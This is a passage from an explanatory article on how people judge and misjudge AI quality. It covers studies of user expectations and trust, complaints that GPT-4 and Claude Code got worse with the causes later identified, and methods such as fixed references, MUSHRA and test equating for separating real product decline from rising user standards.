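Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied the same kind of inference across a much wider range of subjects. Online participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such examples, using questions from 79 tasks, including law, arithmetic and logic puzzles.

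For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not revise their estimate. Vafa and colleagues trained a program to predict revisions. It predicted that a good answer about a television sitcom would barely affect expectations about arithmetic. Overall, it predicted an average chance of revision of 46 percent after a wrong answer and 32 percent after a right one. Its predictions for some pairs also fit Dreyfuss and Raux's model. For example, the program predicted that people would be unlikely to change their minds about whether the AI can do complex chemistry if it got a basic question about color right, but more likely to if it got the question wrong.

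A better model can do worse in practice if people generalize incorrectly from its answers. In a hypothetical case from the paper, one model can do only arithmetic, while another can also do multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. A user has 100 questions of each kind. If the user recognizes that the first model can do only arithmetic, they give it just the arithmetic questions and get 100 right answers. If they see the second model solve a multivariable problem, they may trust it with all 300 questions and get 100 wrong answers on single-variable calculus, even though it is at least as good as the first model on every question.

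Vafa and colleagues then compared eight real models. For each answer, they let y be 1 if the model was right and 0 if it was wrong, and let b be a person's belief that it would be right. The score is

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b),

averaged over many questions and rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. It rewards confidence in right answers and doubt about wrong ones, and a larger α gives more weight to the wrong ones. An α of 1 suits a user who relies on the model whenever it is more likely right than wrong. An α of 99 suits one who insists on 99 percent confidence.

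GPT-4 had the best score for the first user, 0.569, and the worst for the second, cautious user, 0.379. But the best score for the cautious user was only 0.392, from Alpaca, a small and much weaker model. This gap of 0.013 is weak evidence that stronger models mislead cautious users more, especially since the scores come from a sample of 500 pairs of questions and use the program's predictions of what people would believe. Still, GPT-4's much greater ability evidently did not make its mistakes easier for people to anticipate.

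### Do people still misjudge current models?

These experiments tested models that are now very old. A current model would probably solve nearly all of the school problems, since the best models now solve most problems in FrontierMath, a much harder benchmark. If people still made the same predictions, they would be right to be confident about the easy problems but even more wrong to doubt the hard ones.

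In other areas, how hard a task is for people remains a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. *Artificial Effort* (2026) tested language models from several providers on tasks that economists use to make experiment participants work for their pay. The models averaged 100 percent on addition, which economists consider demanding, but struggled with undemanding visual tasks such as counting zeros.

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) uses economic theory to show that an AI with such uneven abilities can be very good on average and still be hard to use productively if users cannot find out where it is reliable. A lucky or unlucky choice of questions in a user's first few tests could then decide whether they adopt it.

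Neither of these 2026 papers measures how people form beliefs about current models, and the public has had three more years to learn which tasks are easy for AI. Vafa and colleagues expected people's generalizations to change with experience and recommended collecting new examples over time. It is therefore unclear how strongly people project in 2026, though the conditions that make projection misleading persist.

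### Trust that people state and reliance they show

Researchers who study how these beliefs affect trust measure different things and call them all trust. Stated trust is what people report, for example on a scale from 1 to 7. Reliance is what they do, such as accepting an answer or handing over a task. Reliance is warranted when people use the AI where it is right and check or avoid it where it is wrong. Participants who gave Morgan all 20 problems relied on it more than those who gave it only the high-school ones, but less of their reliance was warranted.

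What people say about using AI can be a poor guide to what they do. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), almost nobody said they would use AI to find another word for "enjoy", but 54 percent did when they faced the task. More than 21 percent used it to work out what day comes two days after Monday. The opposite happened with Dewey, where almost half of the parents who had seen reasonable mistakes asked for the chatbot but very few went on to use it. They could ask for it just by choosing a link, whereas using it took time and a question to ask.

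### Meeting an AI's strengths or its errors first

People who first see an AI at its best may judge it differently from people who first see it at its worst, even if both groups later see everything it can do. Nourani, Roy and colleagues tested this in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance* (2021) with 110 students and a tool that searched cooking videos. The students had to decide whether kitchen staff were following rules such as using pineapples on no more than three days a week. The tool recognized some things reliably, such as carrots, and others badly, such as pineapples.

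All the students worked through the same rules, but one group began with four that suited the tool's strengths and the other with four that exposed its weaknesses. Students who saw the strengths first got more of the rules wrong. Those who saw the weaknesses first underestimated how well the tool recognized the things it was good at, and were less sure of their estimates. Both effects were modest, with the order explaining roughly 6 percent of the variation.

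Nourani and colleagues think the students who saw the strengths first relied on the tool too much. This is plausible because they also reported using its explanations more, but the researchers did not directly count how often students accepted a wrong result. The order made no difference to how many searches students ran. Explanations made students more confident when predicting the tool's output, but they were right about 60 percent of the time with or without explanations, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

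First impressions may also depend on whether a user can spot an error. *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020), an earlier experiment by Nourani and two colleagues, had people review an AI's work on insects and other arthropods and rate their trust eight times. The order of right and wrong outputs affected stated trust only among people who knew the subject. A lawyer using a legal chatbot might therefore form a more lasting first impression than a tenant who cannot tell that its first answer was wrong.

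Larger experiments found weaker effects. In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction*, Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues showed people blurred photographs with a box that an AI had supposedly drawn around a face. People had six seconds to confirm or move the box. There was no real AI, so the researchers could set the accuracy of the boxes exactly.

In their first experiment, 359 people each judged 40 images, and the AI was right on 60 percent of them. For one group, its accuracy rose from 40 to 80 percent halfway through. For another it fell from 80 to 40 percent, and for the third it stayed at 60 percent. People who saw most of the errors early were slightly less swayed by wrong boxes on difficult images. Their final boxes overlapped the AI's by 19 percent on average, compared with 24 percent in the other two groups.

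Despite this difference, the three groups reported similar trust in the AI. Their average ratings of its accuracy and trustworthiness were 3.06, 3.13 and 3.11 out of 7. People in all three groups mostly relied on the AI when they should have, since their boxes overlapped the AI's by 80 percent when it was right and 18 percent when it was wrong.

The second experiment comes close to testing how a better or worse earlier version affects judgments of the same AI. Another 354 people worked with an AI that was right 40, 60 or 80 percent of the time. The researchers then told them that the AI had been updated, and everyone judged the same 40 images with an AI that was right 60 percent of the time. If people had judged the updated AI against the earlier version, those who started with the 80 percent version should have been disappointed and those who started with the 40 percent version impressed.

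| Accuracy before the "update" | Overlap with the AI's boxes afterwards | Rating afterwards, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 63% | 3.38 |
| 60% | 62% | 3.43 |
| 80% | 61% | 3.34 |

None of these differences was significant, so there was no sign of contrast. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people reset their expectations when they hear that a model has changed. But every group heard the announcement, so the experiment cannot show that it had this effect. Forty images may also be too few to establish a reference point.

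Differences between the tasks probably explain some of the disagreement with the cooking study. A person can check a box around a face by looking at the picture, but checking a search of 30 videos takes much longer. First impressions may matter most when checking is slow, because users then have to decide in advance how much to trust the result. A lease summary is also slow to check, since checking it fully means reading the lease.

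### From computer to friend

Researchers usually study how public trust changes over years by repeating a survey, since a laboratory session lasts minutes. For *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues recruited 12,933 Americans, about 1,000 in each of twelve months between May 2023 and August 2024. They asked each person for the best metaphor for how AI works. Common answers included a tool, a brain, a search engine and an assistant, and a few people called AI a thief.

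One language model scored the metaphors for human-likeness by estimating whether "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it". Another scored them for warmth and competence by measuring how close each metaphor's meaning was to lists of words, such as those used to describe friendly or capable people.

| Quality in the metaphors | Change over the period | Correlation with time |
|---|---|---|
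| Human-likeness | +34% | 0.80 |
| Warmth | +41% | 0.62 |
| Competence | −8% | −0.60 |

People became more likely to compare AI to a friend, a teacher or an assistant, and less likely to compare it to a computer or search engine. The survey covers the same months as the Arena votes, when models improved greatly and voters became more willing to reject both answers. The fall in perceived competence could be another sign of rising standards.

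The scores cannot support that reading. "Computer" and "search engine" score highly for competence, so a person who switches from either to "assistant" lowers the score without necessarily thinking less of AI. The scoring also mistakenly rated "It grinds my gears" and "Shoddy thief" as warm, and a comparison to a "forever friend" as cold. Such errors may average out over thousands of answers, but an 8 percent change is small enough to treat with caution.

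The survey also asked about trust directly. People whose metaphors portrayed AI as warmer or more competent trusted it more, as did those who used it more. Demographics, AI use and the survey date explained 12 percent of the variation in trust, and adding the metaphors and their scores raised this to 21 percent. People who already trust AI may describe it more warmly, so this does not show that friendlier metaphors create trust. The metaphors also do not show that trust rose over the period, because their warmth increased while their competence decreased.

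Cheng and colleagues surveyed different people each month, though they matched each sample to the US population. They recommend following the same people over time, which would show whether individuals change their minds. But it would not show whether their standards had changed, because the AI they were judging would have changed too.

Suppose 60 percent of adults said in 2024 that they trusted AI to explain a lease, and 60 percent say so in 2026. Perhaps neither AI nor the public's standard has changed, or perhaps AI has become much better at explaining leases and people now expect more of it. People may also have been thinking of a free chatbot in 2024 and of an agent that also writes to the landlord in 2026. A rise or fall in the figure would be just as ambiguous, and a fall could be an improvement if people had trusted AI too much before. Most of these explanations could be ruled out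 for Arena because its models were frozen, but survey respondents take "AI" to mean whatever they last used or read about.

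## User complaints that an AI product got worse

A customer who complains that ChatGPT has got worse has named a specific product, whereas survey respondents may have any AI in mind. But the company may have made the product worse, or the user's acceptance threshold may have risen, and the user will probably describe the experience in the same words either way. The company can learn from ten thousand such complaints that many people are unhappy, but not whether the product got worse or their thresholds rose.

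### GPT-4 in the summer of 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and by June some subscribers thought it was declining. One of them, quoted by Futurism, had noticed "a steady degradation of the responses" and missed the old "creativity and liveliness". Peter Welinder, OpenAI's vice president of product, denied that the company had made GPT-4 dumber. He hypothesized that people who use it more heavily start to notice flaws they had missed. The software developer Simon Willison (2023) also thought the novelty had probably worn off, but complained that OpenAI published no proper release notes, so outsiders had to guess whether the model had changed.

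*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared how the March and June versions of GPT-4 answered the same questions. OpenAI still offered both versions to developers. The table shows some of the results.

| Task | What they counted | March | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this number prime? | Correct answers | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Easy programming problems | Replies that ran and passed as sent | 52% | 10% |
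| The same problems | Replies that passed once stripped of extra text | 52% | 70% |
| Questions that require searching Wikipedia | Answers that matched exactly | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| US medical licensing exam | Correct answers | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Opinion poll questions | Questions answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |

Random variation cannot explain the larger differences. When the researchers asked the same version of GPT-3.5 the opinion questions twice, at most 7 percent of its answers changed, compared with 27 percent between its March and June versions.

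GPT-4 had therefore changed, but it had not necessarily become less capable. Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied to the study's first version in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, where they distinguished a model's capabilities from its behavior. A model acquires its capabilities in months of expensive training that the company does not repeat. Companies then regularly fine-tune the model, which is cheaper and shapes how it responds to a given prompt. Fine-tuning can suppress an ability or bring one out, so a model can start answering differently without losing the ability to answer as before.

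### Prime numbers and stray punctuation

In the study's first version, all 500 numbers in the prime test were prime. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6 percent in the March version to 2.4 percent in the June version. Narayanan and Kapoor also tested 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". Because the original test contained only primes, the March version could get nearly full marks and the June version nearly none without either doing any arithmetic.

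Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added 500 composite numbers to balance the test, which produced the scores in the table. The June version's 51.1 percent is about what a model would get by calling nearly everything composite. The March version's 84.0 percent could reflect a shortcut rather than real skill. The composites were chosen at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two-thirds of the composites in that range are even or end in 5. A model that labeled only those numbers composite and all others prime would score about 84 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out all numbers with a factor below 30, which may be why they found the March version no better than the June one.

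The March version's written reasoning only partly fits this explanation. It correctly rejected 16,450 as a prime because it is even. For 19,997, it listed the possible divisors and said none worked, without showing any division. But Chen, Zaharia and Zou checked eight of its answers by hand and found the logic mostly sound, so it may sometimes have worked out the answer.

The June version had clearly stopped following the researchers' instruction to reason step by step, and the average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. Without that instruction, even the March version scored only 59.6 percent. Most of the drop therefore came from skipping the steps, which is a change in behavior.

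The drop in programming scores has a simpler explanation, which is a change in formatting. The researchers asked for code only and sent each reply straight to an automatic judge. The June version wrapped its code in punctuation that makes it display neatly in a chat window but is not valid Python. Of 50 problems, the number solved fell from 26 in March to 5 in June. With the extra text removed, it rose from 26 to 35. The June version was therefore better for a programmer who copied code out of the chat window, but nearly useless for one whose software ran the replies automatically. The opposite happened with the Wikipedia questions, where the March version of GPT-4 sometimes found the right answer but put it in a format that the surrounding software could not read.

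Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that lost capability and changed behavior can feel very similar to a user. When a carefully worded prompt stops working, it helps the user little to hear that the model still has the ability.

The study also did not settle whether the original complaints were right, because it tested neither the ChatGPT website nor the complainers' own conversations. The June version is dated June 13, but the user quoted by Futurism wrote on June 14 that the last couple of weeks had been especially bad. ChatGPT may have received the new version early, or this user may have been noticing old flaws.

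### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, consists of a Claude model and a harness. The harness is the software that controls what instructions the model receives, how much it reasons and how much of its earlier work is available to it.

In March and April 2026, many users complained that Claude had gotten worse. The most detailed complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the chip company AMD's AI group, who posted an analysis of 6,852 saved sessions. According to VentureBeat, Laurenzo concluded that since February Claude had been reasoning less, giving up sooner and editing code before reading enough of it. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, disputed the main conclusion and said the saved sessions no longer contained the model's reasoning because Anthropic had begun hiding it.

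Cherny confirmed that Anthropic had lowered the default reasoning effort, and told users how to raise it. When a user on the forum Hacker News replied that Claude rushed its work even at high effort, Cherny asked for examples to find out whether this was a fault or "within variance". In mid-April, Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* mentioned a theory that users were simply getting used to something that had once felt magical.

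About a week later, on April 23, Anthropic confirmed that much of the decline was real. Its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes.

| Change | Made | Reversed | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 | April 7 | Claude Code seemed less intelligent |
| Bug that kept discarding earlier reasoning | March 26 | April 10 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool |
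| Limit on the length of replies | April 16 | April 20 | Worse code |

Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort because at the high setting the model sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. In the company's tests, the model was slightly less intelligent at medium effort but much faster. Anthropic announced the change in a message in the product, and most users kept the new default. Some missed the message, including a programmer on Hacker News who learned of the change only after the quality "nosedived" and lost perhaps a day repairing the results.

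The bug came from an attempt to save money and time. With each new request, Claude Code normally sends the model its own earlier reasoning, including the reasons for particular edits. Anthropic also keeps a temporary processed copy of the conversation, called a cache, which makes the next request cheaper. If a user leaves a session for over an hour, the cache has expired and the model has to process the whole conversation again. The engineers meant to shorten the conversation by deleting the old reasoning once at that point. The faulty code instead deleted it on every later turn, keeping only the latest block, so the model kept working with less and less record of the reasons for its actions.

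The bug affected only sessions that someone had left and resumed, so two people with the same version could honestly disagree about whether anything was wrong. Willison (2026) had doubted the complaints in 2023 but accepted these. Willison had 11 such sessions open and estimated spending more time in them than in new ones.

The length limit was an instruction to write no more than 25 words between actions and 100 words in a final reply, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic had found no problem with it in several weeks of internal testing. During the investigation, engineers removed the harness's instructions line by line and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3 percent drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the limit.

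### Why "the model is the same" did not settle it

None of the three changes altered the model's weights, and they didn't affect developers who used the model directly through Anthropic's API, the connection for other companies' software. So the model was the same, but users judge the answers they receive, which also depend on the harness. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) calls this version drift, which it defines as a provider keeping the model behind a name but changing how it delivers the model. A provider may also replace the model without changing the name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a test in which ChatGPT-5's balance of harmful to helpful behavior in long conversations reversed within two months, under one API name.

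Anthropic began looking into the reports in early March, but at first found them hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. Neither employees' use nor internal tests initially reproduced the problems. Many employees were using a different build from the public one, and two unrelated experiments hid the caching bug. The bug also passed human and automated code review, and took over a week to find. Clean results from the company's own tests were therefore weak evidence that users were imagining the problems.

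The users were right that Claude Code had declined, though not about everything. Laurenzo dated the start of the decline to February, before any of the three changes. A different change, on February 9, let the model decide how long to think and may have contributed. Many users believed that Anthropic was secretly saving computing power, which the company denied and nobody has proved. InfoQ (2026) reported that Reddit users had also noticed Claude Code passing tasks to a cheaper model, Haiku. Anthropic's explanation did not address this suspicion, which remains open.

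### Telling a worse product from a higher standard

A fault begins at a particular moment, but users' standards usually rise slowly, as they seem to have done among the Arena voters who grew harsher toward frozen models. A change in standards therefore can't easily explain a sudden decline followed by a sudden recovery. Willison (2025) noted that complaints about a model getting worse often prove unfounded, but was writing about a real fault, an update that degraded Claude Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours in August 2025.

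Timing can still mislead, as it did in 2026, when the three changes reached different users on different dates and together looked like a broad, uneven decline. Apparent recoveries can also mislead. According to The Decoder, Anthropic denied a round of complaints about Claude in 2024, and some users later reported that performance had returned to normal.

Specific symptoms are better evidence that a product got worse than a general impression is. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which covers faults in August and September 2025, describes a bug that could put a Thai greeting in the middle of an English answer. Rising user standards can't explain a symptom like that. A complaint that a model has lost "creativity and liveliness" is much harder to check. But vague complaints can be correct, since a model that reasons less may produce work that is only slightly worse.

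Another sign of a real fault is that the same model gives worse answers through one service than through another, since a user who has become pickier should be pickier everywhere. One of the 2025 bugs sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. It affected 16 percent of requests in the worst hour, but never more than 0.18 percent on Amazon's Bedrock service and less than 0.0004 percent on Google's Vertex AI. A customer who sent the same request through two services and repeatedly got worse answers from one would have had good evidence of a fault. The Decoder noted that in 2023, users who thought GPT-4 had declined often pointed to a gap between ChatGPT and the API. That gap would have been stronger evidence of a decline if it had appeared on a known date, because a chat product and an API can have different instructions from the start.

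The most direct check is to run a saved prompt again and compare the new answer with the old one, preferably without knowing which is which. If our tenant had kept the 2023 question and its answer, they could ask the question again. A new answer worse than the saved one would suggest that the product had got worse. If the saved answer now looked just as bad, it would be more likely that the tenant's standards had risen.

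Rerunning a saved prompt also rules out a third possibility, that people have started asking for different things. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) compared models trained on older prompts with models trained on prompts from the same period as the test. The older models lost more often as the time gap grew, even though nobody had altered them.

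In *The AI Blues* (2024), Mike Loukides used saved prompts to examine a general feeling that AI was getting worse. Since the early days, he had been asking models for a Petrarchan sonnet and for a program that tests whether large numbers are prime. The models failed at both tasks for a long time but could do both by 2024. Loukides concluded that people had probably become less forgiving. But he compared successive models from several companies, so his results could not show whether any one product had gotten worse.

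The rerun has to recreate the conditions in which the fault appears. A single saved question would have missed the caching bug, which appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour. The rerun also has to use the same tasks. In April 2026 the company BridgeMind announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3 to 68.3 percent on its test and called this proof of a decline. The researcher Paul Calcraft pointed out that the first run had used 6 tasks and the second 30. On the six tasks common to both runs, the score had dropped by only 2.2 points.

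Even identical tasks need repeating, because a model's answers vary from run to run. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) notes that the answers can depend on the hardware and on which other requests the server is processing, even at settings that should remove all randomness. In January 2026 one outside group was testing Claude Code once a day on 50 programming tasks from the SWE-bench test. A co-author of SWE-bench warned that so few tasks would give noisy results, though Anthropic's Thariq Shihipar confirmed a harness fault that had lasted from January 26 to 28.

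If Claude Code has a 60 percent chance of solving each task, random variation could make one day's score on 50 tasks 14 points too high or too low. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 60 to 57 percent, a tester would need about 4,200 attempts before the change and as many after it. Few users could run that many, and a fault that caused such a small drop might never show up in their own tests.

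### The cost of each mistake

Seven weeks passed between Anthropic's first change and its full explanation. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* that some customers had canceled their subscriptions and felt "gaslit" by the company's early responses. One engineer said that people had started to question the quality of their own work. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security company TrustedSec, warned that inexperienced programmers would miss Claude's mistakes and put serious defects into working software. The early responses also made later reassurances harder to believe. After Anthropic announced the fixes, one user still doubted that it had resolved everything.

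Searching for a fault also takes a lot of work, and it may find no single cause. In October 2025 OpenAI investigated complaints about Codex, its coding agent, although usage figures showed no sign of trouble. According to *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), some of the company's best engineers worked on nothing else for a week. They sorted through more than 100 reports a day, removed over 60 internal switches and reviewed more than 100 past code changes.

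OpenAI found no large fault in Codex that would explain a steady decline. It did find several small ones, including slightly worse results on some older hardware and a bug that made Codex change languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25 percent of sessions. Users had also connected more outside tools to Codex over time, and OpenAI's tests suggested that simpler setups worked better. Pressure from complaints could also lead a company to undo a real improvement. If OpenAI had responded to the 2023 programming scores by restoring the March version of GPT-4, users would have lost the better code along with the stray punctuation.

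The Codex search also missed a fault that had shipped on October 1, 2025, a month before OpenAI published its findings. John Zachary Fitch, a Codex user, describes it in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*. A security change altered the settings that Codex passed to the programs it ran, and some of those programs fell back to other ways of working. According to Fitch, the problem appeared only in the public release and only on certain computers, and it produced no obvious error message. Fitch reported it on January 8, 2026, with the cause and steps to reproduce it, and the fix is dated the next day.

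## Methods for keeping an evaluation standard fixed

OpenAI's engineers spent a week looking for a large fault in Codex without knowing how much of users' unhappiness came from rising standards. A company can estimate that share by having people regularly judge a fixed reference, an item or system that never changes.

### Subtracting the drift

Suppose a company sells a chatbot that explains leases, and pays a panel of tenants to mark answers as acceptable or not. To correct for drift, it would

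1. choose several frozen models or saved answers as fixed references;
2. mix the reference answers with the product's, unlabeled and in the same proportion every month;
3. record what share of each the tenants accept;
4. subtract the references' change from the product's.

| | January | June | Change in points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 80% | 72% | −8 | −0.442 |
| Fixed references | 70% | 63% | −7 | −0.315 |
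| Corrected change | | | −1 | −0.127 |

With the references, the company has to explain a decline of only one point, or about −0.13 in log-odds, instead of eight.

The log-odds of a share p are ln(p/(1 − p)). They are useful because drift can't lower every product's share by the same number of points. A product that tenants accepted only 5 percent of the time could not lose 7 points. Suppose that, in the verdict model from the opening section, judges' perceptions of an answer vary randomly around its quality, following a logistic curve. A higher threshold then lowers every answer's log-odds by the same amount. On the log-odds scale, drift alone would have lowered the product's share from 80 to 74.5 percent, which leaves 2.5 points to explain. The company should choose between the two scales before it sees the results.

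The correction also adds noise, because the references' acceptance rates are estimates too. If each percentage in the table comes from 1,000 independent judgments, the uncorrected change of −8 points is uncertain by about 3.7 points either way, and the corrected change of −1 point by about 5.6. Reducing that 5.6 to one point would take roughly 31,000 judgments for each percentage.

The correction assumes that tenants became harsher toward the product by the same amount as toward the references. If that assumption is wrong, collecting more judgments will not fix the error. Suppose the old models are wordy, the product is concise, and tenants have grown tired of wordy answers. Drift might then account for only 2 points of the product's fall, and subtracting 7 would hide most of a real decline.

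The company can test the assumption that drift is shared by treating each reference in turn as the product and correcting it with the others. If the assumption holds, almost no drift should remain, as Chen and colleagues found for most of the Arena models they checked this way.

The references should also resemble the product. Few pairs stayed on Arena for six months or more, and most of those were open models from 2023. Rejections of these long-lived pairs rose by 1.10 points a month, compared with 1.71 for all frozen pairs. A company that relied only on them could have removed less than two-thirds of the drift affecting a typical pair.

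### Saving the answers themselves

A chatbot used as a fixed reference can change even if its product name stays the same. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) describes an experiment in which several chatbots repeatedly scored the same presidential actions and proposed reforms over a month. For four of the five setups, scores given to the same actions 25 days apart differed by an average of 0.46 to 0.62 points. For the fifth, Mistral, the difference kept growing, from 0.67 to about 1.0, mostly because of a single change to its system in the middle of the month. Some of these differences are probably ordinary variation between runs, but the chatbots could also search the web, so the news may have changed their answers.

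These chatbots were acting as judges, so the result also matters to developers who use an AI model to grade other models. A hosted grader can drift just as a person can. The developer can use a dated version of the grader, or check for drift by having it regrade a saved set of answers every month.

Saving complete questions and answers is safest. If the company also keeps the original ratings and its instructions to judges, it can rerun a saved question to see whether the product has changed and how far standards have moved. Suppose new judges rate the old and new answers without knowing which is which, and their average ratings out of 5 are as follows:

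| Answer | Rated in 2023 | Rated in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Saved 2023 answer | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| New 2026 answer | – | 3.8 |

Judges in 2026 rate the new answer 0.2 points higher than the old one, and they rate the old one 0.6 points lower than judges did in 2023. A company that compared only the old answer's 2023 score of 4.2 with the new answer's 2026 score of 3.8 would wrongly conclude that its product had declined.

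The method can still fail in several ways. If the law has changed, an answer that was correct in 2023 is now wrong, and judges are right to mark it down. Judges may also recognize an answer they have rated before. They may rate the saved answer lower because they see it beside the new one, as may have happened to the 2013 voices when listeners heard them beside modern systems. The company can check for this contrast effect by having a second group judge the saved answers without seeing the new ones.

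This method also needs many saved answers. The Duke researchers repeated only one research idea per person as a control, which left their corrected result too uncertain to show whether the AI system had improved.

### Asking "which is better?" and "is it good enough?" separately

Chen and colleagues propose an experiment in which judges say which of two answers is better and, separately, whether each is acceptable. A company can ask judges both questions about its product's answers and reference answers, without allowing ties. If the tenants' questions and the reference answers stay the same, the two results together narrow down the cause.

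| Product's acceptance rate | Product's wins against the reference | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Steady | Judges have become harsher |
| Falls | Fall | The product has got worse |
| Steady | Rise | The product has improved and judges have become harsher |
| Rises | Steady | Judges have become more lenient |

A forced choice makes people guess when two answers seem equally good, which adds noise but favors neither answer if the company randomizes the order in which they appear. Someone who has just chosen the better answer may feel obliged to call it acceptable, so half the judges could answer the acceptability question first.

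### Benchmark voices in the Blizzard Challenge

In 2008, the organizers of the Blizzard Challenge, a speech synthesis contest, added two systems from earlier years as fixed references. One was set up much like a 2006 entry built with the Festival toolkit, and the other copied a 2005 entry. In *The Blizzard Challenge 2008*, Karaiskos, King and colleagues (2008) wrote that it was probably impossible to calibrate ratings precisely between years, but that it might be possible to calibrate rankings approximately. A team that ranked below Festival in 2007 and above it in 2008 could believe that its system had improved.

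The organizers kept both benchmarks the next year and added a third from 2007. King and Karaiskos (2009), in *The Blizzard Challenge 2009*, warned readers not to compare absolute scores between years, because the sentences, listeners and competing systems all changed. They explained that a human recording can fix the top of the five-point scale, but only the other systems in the test calibrate the rest. They also kept the scores of a team that withdrew after the listening test, because its voice had affected the other teams' scores.

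Ranking a system above or below a benchmark doesn't show how far apart they are. A team that moves from just below Festival to just above it may have improved very little, while a team already above Festival could improve greatly without passing another benchmark. The benchmarks also weren't fully fixed, because the organizers applied the same method to the recordings chosen for each contest, and Festival might suit one speaker better than another. The 2008 and 2009 contests did use the same English recordings. Teams in 2009 also had to synthesize the complete 2007 and 2008 test sets, so that researchers could use the same sentences from different years in later experiments.

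### MUSHRA tests

The listening test called MUSHRA puts references at both ends of the scale in every comparison. Its name stands for "multiple stimuli with hidden reference and anchor". Here "anchor" means a deliberately poor sample and has nothing to do with anchoring bias. A listener

1. plays a high-quality recording labeled as the reference;
2. switches between several versions of the same sentence, which include the test systems, an unlabeled copy of the reference and the poor sample;
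3. rates each version from 0 to 100, where 80 or more means "excellent" and less than 20 means "bad".

To exclude people who are not listening carefully, researchers discard listeners who rate the hidden copy of the reference below 90 in more than 15 percent of comparisons. Listeners also have a labeled reference, so they don't have to remember what good speech sounds like.

Varadhan, Gulati and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking MUSHRA*, tested the method with 492 listeners and three synthetic voices in each of two languages, Hindi and Tamil. One result supports the method. Listeners gave the same Hindi system 68.99 and 68.47 when it appeared twice in an extended test. That test also included a better voice, but the other systems' scores changed by less than two points out of 100 from the original test. These scores were much steadier than those of the 2013 Blizzard voices, which fell by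 a point out of five, though adding one better voice is only a small change of context.

Changing the references had a larger effect. In another version of the test, the researchers removed the labeled reference and left only the hidden copy.

| Language | Labeled reference? | Best synthetic voice | Human recording | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | Yes | 67.7 | 84.2 | 16.5 |
| Hindi | No | 68.8 | 76.4 | 7.6 |
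| Tamil | Yes | 71.4 | 85.2 | 13.8 |
| Tamil | No | 76.6 | 78.7 | 2.1 |

Here too, Varadhan and colleagues suspect that listeners reward a voice for resembling the reference, and direct comparisons support this. In a blind comparison, listeners slightly preferred the best synthetic Tamil voice to the human recording.

The poor sample in the Hindi test was the standard kind, a human recording with the higher frequencies removed. It was meant to score low but scored 70.8, above all three synthetic voices, presumably because it kept the speaker's natural rhythm. A much worse sample in the Tamil test did score low, at 20.1, but listeners still didn't rate the synthetic voices close to the human one.

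The rule for excluding listeners assumes that the human recording is the best sample. If a synthetic voice is better, a careful listener may rate the human recording below 90 and be excluded for it. Stricter versions of the rule raised the human recording's score and lowered the systems' scores, without changing the ranking. A MUSHRA score therefore depends on how the researchers label the reference, how poor they make the worst sample and whom they exclude, so a team comparing its scores over the years has to keep all three the same.

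### Placing different tests on one scale

Test writers have to replace questions as they become too easy or leak out. Test equating lets them compare scores anyway, usually by repeating some questions from the old test in the new one. In a common form of item response theory, the statistics behind many standardized tests, the chance of a correct answer is

P(correct) = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a describes how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50 percent.

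Suppose a 2024 test and a 2026 test share 50 questions, and every question has a discrimination of a = 1. A 2024 model solves 25 of the shared questions, and a 2026 model solves 44. Each model also solves half of the remaining questions on its own test. If we set the difficulty of the shared questions at 0, the 2024 model's ability is 0 and the 2026 model's is ln(44/6), or about 2. Since the 2026 model solves half of the questions that appear only on the 2026 test, their difficulty must also be about 2, and the 2024 model would solve only 12 percent of them.

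Equating keeps a harder test from hiding improvement between models, but it fails if the shared questions have leaked. If the 2026 model had been trained on them and solved 48 instead of 44, its estimated ability would rise from 2 to about 3.2. The new questions would also seem harder than they are, which would distort the score of every later model tested on them.

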